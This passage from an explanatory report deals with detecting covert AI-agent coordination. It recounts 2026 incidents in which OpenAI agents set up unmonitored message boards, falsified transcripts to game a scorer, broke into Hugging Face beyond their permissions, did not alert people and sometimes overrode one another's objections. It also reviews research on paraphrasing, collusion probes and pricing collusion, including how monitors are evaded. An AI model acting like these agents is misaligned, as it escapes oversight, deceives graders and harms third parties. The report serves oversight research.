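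Giving a monitor new information can help more than adding a model from another company. Firoozfar and colleagues' full guide to coded language made all three of their models more accurate, but no general guide would explain what "aunt" means to Ruth and Tom. Five models from five companies would probably all miss the hidden meaning if none had access to facts about the family. One model with access to a record of the aunt's death might notice that something was wrong. No study here tested giving monitors this kind of private knowledge, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on the comparison with the Chicago readers.

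### False alarms and cost

Acting on any single flag catches the most codes, but it also lets every monitor's false alarms through. Suppose that 100,000 messages include 350 coded ones, the rate Wan and colleagues found in restaurant reviews. Each monitor misses 32.5% of the codes, as in Kohli's test, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent messages. Suppose also that false alarms overlap as much as misses do. The beta-binomial model then gives these figures:

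| Monitor added | Extra codes caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 236 | about 1,000 | 4 |
| Second | 47 | about 600 | 13 |
| Third | 20 | about 430 | 22 |

False alarms increase more slowly than they would if the monitors' mistakes were independent, because several monitors often flag the same innocent message. But each additional monitor still finds fewer new codes than the one before, and investigators waste more time on false alarms for each new code found. Whether the third monitor is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed code could do. Investigators might accept twenty-two false alarms to stop a serious leak, but be less willing to accept them to catch a rude restaurant review.

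Requiring two of the three monitors to agree would reduce false alarms to about 0.7% of innocent messages. But the panel would still miss 30.5% of codes, only slightly fewer than one monitor alone, and would cost about three times as much to run if all three read everything.

The second monitor would have less to check if it were given only the messages that the first one flagged, as in Ma and colleagues' defence against disguised abuse. In the same example, this would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.4% but raise the share of missed codes from 32.5% to about 46%. The second monitor can correct the first one's false alarms, but it never checks the codes that the first one missed.

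## What AI agents did when they were meant to be isolated

The monitors in those comparisons at least received the messages they had to judge. In two incidents in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged tens of thousands of messages in places no monitor was reading. One group used a software store inside OpenAI, and hundreds of the agents in that group went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other group used a nearly abandoned German wiki.

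### Notes in a software store

OpenAI trains and tests many agents in sandboxes, and most are supposed to have no contact with each other. In spring 2026, many could still download software packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents didn't have to break into anything because the company had given them shared access to the store.

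Over the following weeks, agents also used the store to reach the internet, and by 4 July their activity had overloaded the store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had found a different way to leave notes in the rebuilt store.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the days that followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access to some systems and copied some private data. Nearly all of them ran on a research model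 that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among these.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the proof without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained this way. Much of the work on the board went into fooling that scorer, and most agents joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to METR, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they already had.

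The agents shared discoveries even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own result, so that others could learn from the outcome. METR found a few explicit trades of favours but did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

### How the investigators worked

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. They acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from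 inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To find out how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three, and OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and a likely author for six more.

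Wartime censors could not have made this check, because they had no list of all the coded letters in the post. The investigators had such a list only for the main board, but the agents also communicated elsewhere in the store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication in the store. METR thinks the outside services carried only a small share of the total, but gives no figure.

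GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the reading, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Goel and colleagues had found that models were similarly lenient when grading other models that resembled them.

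### Falsified transcripts

About 7% of the transcripts were partly false. At least 96 recorded a command that the agent had not run, or a result that the command had not produced. The agents had worked out together on the board how to fake these records, so that the scorer they imagined would think they had earned their answers honestly.

All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More careful falsification would be harder to detect, so the 7% may be too low. The investigators' first search for deception missed all the falsified commands, and the later search that counted 96 transcripts missed at least one known case.

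According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim unless its monitors use a different record. According to both OpenAI and METR, the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader and seldom wrote about hiding from people.

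The agents also don't seem to have disguised their chain of thought to fool the scorer. A search of all the transcripts found no sign of this, and the agents often wrote openly about what they planned to fake. A monitor that read only the commands and results could therefore have been misled more easily than one that also read the chain of thought.

### Agents that refused

Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI quotes one that described the intrusion as "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Others objected only to particular steps. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it. METR thinks the objecting agent probably took part in the attack.

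Scruples like these rarely changed what happened. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent stopped because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The figures may miss some refusals, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators had transcripts only from those that had used or looked at the board.

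No agent alerted a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. An overseer could at least help the agents that saw no way to report by giving every agent an obvious one, but nobody has tested whether these agents would have used it.

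### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, a group of outside researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on the public internet. Most were on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old German site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 names over six weeks.

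These agents had to look up answers on the web under time pressure. They were supposed to read web pages but not write to them. They first managed to post on the wiki on 24 May, when they began saving lists of useful links. On 16 June the number of posts jumped, and the agents started addressing each other directly, asking for answers and sharing ways around their restrictions.

The researchers could see the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them. The wiki did not keep very short edits, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI partly because the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. ictbusiness.biz's *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* adds that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident, so the attribution no longer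 depends on these clues.

collusion.wiki concludes that this was probably a different group of agents from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the habit was not peculiar to a single test.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found more gathering places, the first within hours of the report. Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites, with activity both before and after the period the researchers had first described. The agents may have switched to other sites when they lost the wiki, as bidders and bridge players seem to have switched channels when they lost one, or they may have been using several sites all along.

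### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

On 26 August, OpenAI and METR published their reports on the Hugging Face attack without explicitly mentioning the wiki. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the incident.

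Visits to the wiki suggest that OpenAI knew much earlier. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear in the wiki's traffic on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI discovered the board and intervened. The addresses can't show what the visitors understood, but if the inference is right, OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did.

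OpenAI described the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases.

Both points have some merit. OpenAI's August account included a hypothetical example, which the company called highly representative, of agents exchanging answers to test questions on a shared page. Agents did much the same on the wiki. But readers of the example could not have known that agents had really done this on a stranger's website or left thousands of posts there. A second, apparently separate case also helps other companies that run agents judge how common the behaviour is.

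Nolan reports that no US law required disclosure. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

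On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under the framework. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what outsiders learn.

### Who noticed, and what they did

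The timeline below combines dates from OpenAI's technical report and collusion.wiki. The last row also draws on *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in the store, and agents reaching the internet | The board stayed in use |
| By 19 June | The wiki's administrator was deleting pages written by agents | The agents noticed and kept posting |
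| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI-linked addresses viewed the wiki | Posts almost stopped the next day |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The store broke down under the agents' activity | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
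| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity involving the store | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |
| Late August | Outside researchers searching the web found the wiki | They published on 4 September |

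OpenAI staff saw the board in the store twice before the outage, in late May and on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security problem and closed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI stopped the tests 68 days after the first note in the store and eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

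The alerts came from security tools detecting side effects, such as unusual network activity, and none came from a monitor reading the agents' messages. Side effects are useful clues because agents can't easily avoid them, but they don't show what the agents are planning. On 27 June the responders had correctly identified the message board but still thought the test could continue.

OpenAI had monitors reading the chain of thought in many of its training runs and most of the work of its internal coding agents, but not in the July tests. It later concluded that its current monitor would have detected the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in came about two and a half days after the agents started leaving notes in the rebuilt store, so the alert would have had to come within about a day and a half of the first notes.

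That estimate is encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic. It describes OpenAI's monitor in late August, after its researchers had used the incident to improve their detection of this behaviour. OpenAI does not report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. An alarm would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

### Readable messages in an unwatched place

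The agents' messages were mostly readable. The agents asked for help, offered files and reported results in clipped English, often in capitals and full of technical shorthand. The investigators found many messages hard to follow without context, but the agents had no private code for hiding their meaning from a monitor. Better tools for detecting steganography or coded words would therefore have added little. Paraphrasing could not have helped either, because the messages did not pass through anyone who could reword them.

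OpenAI had provided the store so that agents could fetch software. It was an unmodelled channel because the company's plan for isolating the agents did not treat it as a place where they could write to each other. After late May some employees knew that agents could do this, but OpenAI did not change the plan. Lampson worried that nobody could make a complete list of channels. In this case someone had found a missing channel, but the information did not reach the people who controlled the tests.

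By Cachin's measure, these agents were hardly hiding, and a simple test would have shown a monitor that something was wrong. The board's part of the store held about 20 million entries, but only about 1.2 million belonged to messages and shared files. The investigators sampled the rest and judged that less than 5% of it looked like ordinary use. Edits to the wiki rose from about two a year to thousands in a month.

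Chain-of-thought monitoring can reveal a channel even if the overseer hasn't listed it, because an agent that finds a message board may write about it in its reasoning. Many of these agents did, often with great excitement. An overseer who monitored every agent could have learned of the channel from any of them.

On 13 July the agents also began to sign some messages, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys that others could use to check their signatures, and the group sent 429 signed messages that day. Schroeder de Witt had warned that authentication would defeat overseers who pose as collaborators, and these agents adopted it within five days of setting up their board. However, at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

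### Where the habit came from

OpenAI believes the agents learned to communicate like this in training. It teaches its models to divide work among several agents using an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that other agents were present and started to reply. Training then reinforced the habit by rewarding some of the runs in which it had helped.

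OpenAI looked for this pattern in one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the collaboration tool and see whether the behaviour still appears. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so the cause may not be specific to OpenAI's training.

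Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find and use the board. In later experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, the models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with a commercial product's instructions and software.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had used it. High-risk code must now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the group of machines it runs on, so that a single failure does not let an agent out. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing other services that such agents can reach. These channel restrictions make some work harder, since agents often need software packages or web pages. OpenAI allows certain workloads limited access to stored copies of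 web pages.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For models in the class of Sol's successor, Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and is working on a system that ends tests automatically if nobody responds.

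The company also plans to reward agents during training for stopping when a task is impossible, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack authority. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI has not yet published results on how well these changes work together. The monitors depend on reasoning that stays readable, and Nolan reports that Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The isolation measures do not depend on readable reasoning, but they can fail if engineers overlook a route, as they did with the store. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the sandboxes regularly and look for such routes.

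## Experiments with monitors of AI agents

OpenAI's agents wrote openly in places that no monitor was reading. In most laboratory experiments, by contrast, a monitor sees the messages but some of the agents hide their coordination. The researchers decide which groups collude, so they can count how many a monitor misses. But most of these agents collude only because someone told them to, and this has inflated some of the best scores.

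### What paraphrasing removed and what it damaged

According to Denamganaï, Motwani and colleagues (2024) proved that paraphrasing cannot remove information that a sender conveys by choosing what to say, and Mathew and colleagues (2025) found that models trained against an overseer can learn hidden signals that survive paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing text reduces how much hidden information it can carry. In experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in 2023, it limited the encoding schemes they had built to about three bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words).

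In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly revealed the applicant's nationality, and to accept or reject each application from the summary alone. In their data, nationality fully determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time, so a model that decided correctly nearly every time must have picked up the hidden signal.

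The experiment used six signals, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the summaries. A language model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each signal. Its instructions were either mild (reword the text but keep every detail) or aggressive (disrupt anything that could carry a signal).

| Where the signal was | Correct decisions without paraphrasing | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
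|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Mild paraphrasing destroyed only one of the six signals. Aggressive paraphrasing disrupted all four signals in the formatting and wording, but barely affected the two in the meaning.

Paraphrasing also damaged the summaries. A language model that compared samples with the originals judged that mild paraphrasing had preserved the content in 97% of cases and aggressive paraphrasing in 84%. Some errors were serious, such as a paraphrase that turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold mistake. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered the share of correct decisions only from 69% to 66%. But the share of bad applications that the model rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because vaguer wording hid warning signs such as high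 expenses. An overseer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed this drop.

The researchers planted these signals through training, and signals that arise on their own may be noisier and easier to destroy. A stronger paraphraser would probably make fewer factual errors, but it would not help against signals carried by the text's meaning. *Despite Instructions* (2026) tested frontier agents and found that paraphrasing weakened their hidden communication but did not reliably end it.

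Anwar and colleagues also trained a paraphraser by rewarding it for making a model's coded reasoning useful to an outsider without changing the answer that the model itself drew from it. The outsider then understood the reasoning almost as well as the model did. For an overseer, this is better than destroying a signal, because it reveals what the signal was about. But the test used a very small code and simple puzzles about coin flips. In a related test, outsiders decoded more of the reasoning when the researchers made them think longer.

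### Comparing a partner with an outsider

By Cachin's measure, a monitor that reads only messages can do no better than guess if coded and innocent messages have the same distribution. Denamganaï designed an experiment to meet this condition. One seller in a simulated market sent scripted remarks, chosen in the same way whether or not another seller knew a code. The messages therefore contained no evidence of the code, and only the other seller's behaviour could reveal it.

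To see whether the partner reacts to wording that an outsider ignores, the test replays recorded prompts, so nobody has to run the market again:

1. Take a prompt that the partner received, including the sender's message, and ask the partner's model several times what it would do.
2. Replace the message with a paraphrase that keeps its meaning, and ask again.
3. Repeat both steps with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that has the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes.

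The replies fall into four categories, depending on whether the seller lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price. If p(a) is the share of replies in category a before paraphrasing and q(a) the share afterwards, the change in behaviour is

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|.

Suppose the partner lowers its price in 80% of replies to the original message and 20% of replies to the paraphrase, and holds it in the rest. The change is then 0.6. Replies also vary by chance, so the method subtracts the change between two batches of replies to the same unaltered message. The final score is the partner's change minus the outsider's.

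Each market had three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, and lasted ten simulated hours. Denamganaï ran ten markets in each of five conditions and tested 40 messages per condition, or 40 of each kind where the code appeared alongside a stated intention. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged from the sender's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
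|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, sender states its intention openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and a code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Code plus a stated intention | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) when they agreed, 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

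The comparison distinguished the markets with a code from those without one, but the message monitor did not. When it read all the sellers' messages, it flagged nearly every market and never named the colluding pair. Denamganaï counts the nine flags in the first row as false alarms, but the sellers in those markets were openly discussing price floors, which many overseers would want to know about.

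The result depends on favourable conditions. The researcher supplied the code, a script wrote the sender's messages, and the pair did not know about the test. Denamganaï lists several kinds of collusion that it would miss:

- codes carried by what a message means;
- agents that expect the test or can authenticate their messages;
- collusion through shared incentives, with no private signal;
- conventions that come from a model's training, because an outsider copied from the same model would know them too.

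The last of these is a particular concern for an overseer who runs many copies of one model. A model from a different company might help, but Denamganaï leaves testing this to future work.

An overseer also needs a suspect before running the test. In the later markets, checking 160 messages took 7,360 replies, or 46 per message. A group of a thousand agents contains about half a million pairs, so an overseer could check only a few of those pairs this way.

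Anwar and colleagues' measure covers one of the gaps because it compares what the two readers can work out from the original message, without a paraphrase. On the loan summaries, the model that knew the signal made the right decision 27 to 52 percentage points more often than an outsider did, across all six signals, including the two in the meaning. But an overseer has to guess what the hidden information is about to choose a suitable task, and a confused outsider can make the difference look too large. For one signal, asking the outsider to rewrite the summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which cut the difference by a third.

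A message can also be vague instead of coded. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that partners and monitors react differently to vague speech, so a partner may act on a message that a monitor lets pass.

### Looking inside the agents

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. In the most common kind, the researcher collects activations from two groups, such as colluding and honest agents, and fits a weight for each number. A new agent's score is the weighted sum of its activations, and a higher score means they look more like a colluder's.

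Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) combined such scores across a group in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained probes on discussions in which committees of four agents voted on 50 cases. In half of the discussions, some members had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote secretly. One method took the highest score in the group, while another compared the average of the two highest scores with the average of the other two.

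Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the committee discussions, probes reached 1.00 for all four models tested. The researchers then applied the same probes to a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and secretly signalled to another. The best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00, although the probes had not been trained on this kind of collusion.

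Monitors that read the players' conversation could not tell games with collusion from games without it unless they had seen examples of the kind of signal the players were using. The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

The probes did worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the best method for one model caught 38% of the collusion in these tasks, compared with 100% in blackjack. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 36 honest runs of the six tasks and 20 honest blackjack games. Even if none of the 20 games set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. The best method also differed between models and tasks,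 and an overseer would have to choose one in advance.

Rose and colleagues tested one setting where nobody had told the agents to collude. Pairs of agents had to check each other's work, but a software fault kept them from seeing enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five methods were no better than guessing at identifying these rounds, and the best scored 0.73. The researchers acknowledge that some of these agents may have judged badly rather than colluded.

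### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In the committee discussions, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had instructions to collude. A probe could therefore have scored perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent did. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding honest agents that resembled colluders.

The experiment included 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 honest discussions, all based on the same 50 cases. Of the honest discussions, 700 were ordinary. In another 600, some agents coordinated privately for a legitimate reason. In 300, agents received the instruction to collude along with a note saying they had decided not to, and they refused. The remaining 300 involved open pressure towards the colluders' preferred option, either from members who favoured it or from a public notice about costs.

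A probe trained by the published method did no better than chance at distinguishing agents that colluded from agents that refused, with an AUROC of 0.46. A second published detector, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, flagged 88% of the colluding agents and 85% of those that refused.

Earlier scores also looked better because monitors were tested after the vote. A monitor that sees the votes can look for votes for the colluders' option, and this rule scored 0.990 without a language model. The rule is useless before the vote, when an overseer could still intervene. Language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every monitor before the vote and counted all 1,000 attempts, including the 588 that failed.

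| Monitor | Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0% |
| Classifier given each agent's public position in every round | 5% |
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Two language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Two classifiers trained on the text of messages | 18% and 20% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
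| Probe trained to tell colluders from the look-alikes | 86% |

The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks. That probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly when the model's input included their instructions, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again. It also flagged 59% of the groups in which agents had received the instruction but never acted on it.

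To test whether a probe can detect the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction but told them they could choose whether to take part. 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart cannot rely on the instruction, because both groups received it. The probe still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers had removed the instruction. This suggests that activations contain some trace of the decision, but the probe missed more than half of the attempts when used as a monitor. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents that had coordinated in private.

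Mohsin and Rahman also argue that comparing probes with text monitors is unfair, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the preferred option in public before the vote. They treat the classifier that knew every agent's public position as an upper limit on what a reader of the messages could catch. That classifier caught 5% of attempts, but the other four text monitors in the table all caught more, so the messages must have contained clues besides the positions. Their broader point is still right, since even the best of these monitors missed three-quarters of the attempts.

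A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the overseer cannot see the instruction, such as when an outsider has slipped it into a document that the agent reads. Training can also give an agent a hidden goal. In one experiment, the researchers trained the collusive goal into some of the agents and gave them no instruction. The probe trained against the look-alikes flagged every group that contained these agents, but also 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The probe trained on agents' choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the colluding groups.

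In a version of the test that combined all the agents' scores, telling agents about the probe reduced the share of attempts caught from 87% to 71%. The share fell to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade the probe. Setting a new threshold recovered much of the loss.

Collusion that nobody requested, the kind OpenAI saw in July, remains the least certain case. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to published examples of agents approving each other's work. The probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues used the same basic set-up but found open talk of collusion in only two of their 229 cases. This may be because they ran their own agents and searched the reasons the agents gave for approving work. An overseer therefore can't assume that probes will detect collusion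 better than reading what agents write, or the reverse.

### Sellers with no need for messages

None of these methods can be expected to detect agents that coordinate only by watching what the others do. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues (2020) studied coordinated this way. Each program estimated the profit each price would bring and updated its estimates as it tried different prices. The programs learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts and rewarding a return to high prices.

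There is some evidence of this outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. However, most research on pricing programs covers markets with only two sellers, where collusion is easiest.

Language models can also coordinate without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether language-model sellers raise prices together without being asked to, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports that they do. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets by specialising in different products, again without messages.

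Lee and Park had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. Each seller saw its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its total profit so far. With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47, and the collusive price, which earned them the most together, was 1.92, or 31% higher. With three sellers, the prices were 1.37 and 2.00, a difference of 46%. If two sellers went from the competitive price to the collusive one, the share of customers who bought anything would fall from about 94% to 73%.

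To measure how far sellers had moved, Lee and Park used a score from Calvano and colleagues:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (highest joint profit − competitive profit),

where all profits are per seller. A score of 0 means competition, 1 means perfect collusion, and a price war gives a negative score. With two sellers, each earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the collusive one, so an average profit of 0.28 gives a score of about 0.5.

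All three commercial models tested kept colluding when a third seller joined the market. The sellers exchanged no messages that could be monitored, but they did write a chain of thought. Lee and Park compared the influences that each model described in its reasoning with those that statistical tests found in its prices. GPT-5's account matched its behaviour best in the three-seller markets, yet it charged more than the competitive price in both two-seller and three-seller markets. A truthful chain of thought therefore doesn't show that a seller is competing.

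Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the chain of thought is not enough alone to prevent collusion. Their evidence is weaker against a monitor that looks for intentions to cooperate, because the most collusive model stated such intentions accurately. Collusion is harder to detect when a seller's reasoning mentions only its own long-term profit, because an honest seller could write the same reasoning.

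Outcome checks, like the ones for too many lucky guesses at bridge, would avoid this problem. But the score above requires the competitive profit, which Lee and Park could calculate because they had set the costs and demand. In a real market, an overseer would have to estimate costs and demand, and prices can be high for reasons other than coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some of them adopted faster pricing software.

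An overseer who runs the agents can first test them in a simulated market, which competition authorities usually cannot do. The overseer could force one seller to cut its price and watch how the others respond. If they cut their own prices sharply and later returned to the high level together, that would be much better evidence of collusion than the high price alone. However, agents might behave differently in a simulation, especially if they recognised it as one.

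The overseer could also mix different agents among the sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion is harder to sustain when some sellers put less weight on future profits than others. If that holds in practice, collusion would last most easily in a market where every seller is a copy of the same agent, and mixing agents could weaken it without the overseer having to detect anything.

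## Where AI agents differ from human evaders

People have been evading monitors for much longer than AI agents have, but their record is an imperfect guide to what agents will do. Bidders, spies and bridge players often had another way to signal after somebody closed the first one. Concluding that agents probably will too means assuming that they settle on conventions about as easily as people do, have similar reasons to coordinate, are about as hard to inspect, and respond to punishment in much the same way. All four assumptions are partly wrong, so the human record makes agents look easier to control than they are in some respects and harder in others.

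### Agreeing without meeting

Ruth and Tom had to talk to agree on their code, and the volunteers who matched on "rose" relied on a shared culture. Copies of one language model share all of their training, so they might be able to settle on a code without talking first.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this with 301 people and 16 models in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 12 open questions, such as requests to name a city, a disease or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants were told just to answer, some to match an unknown partner's answer, and some to differ from it. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

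| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering freely | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Trying to match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Trying to differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

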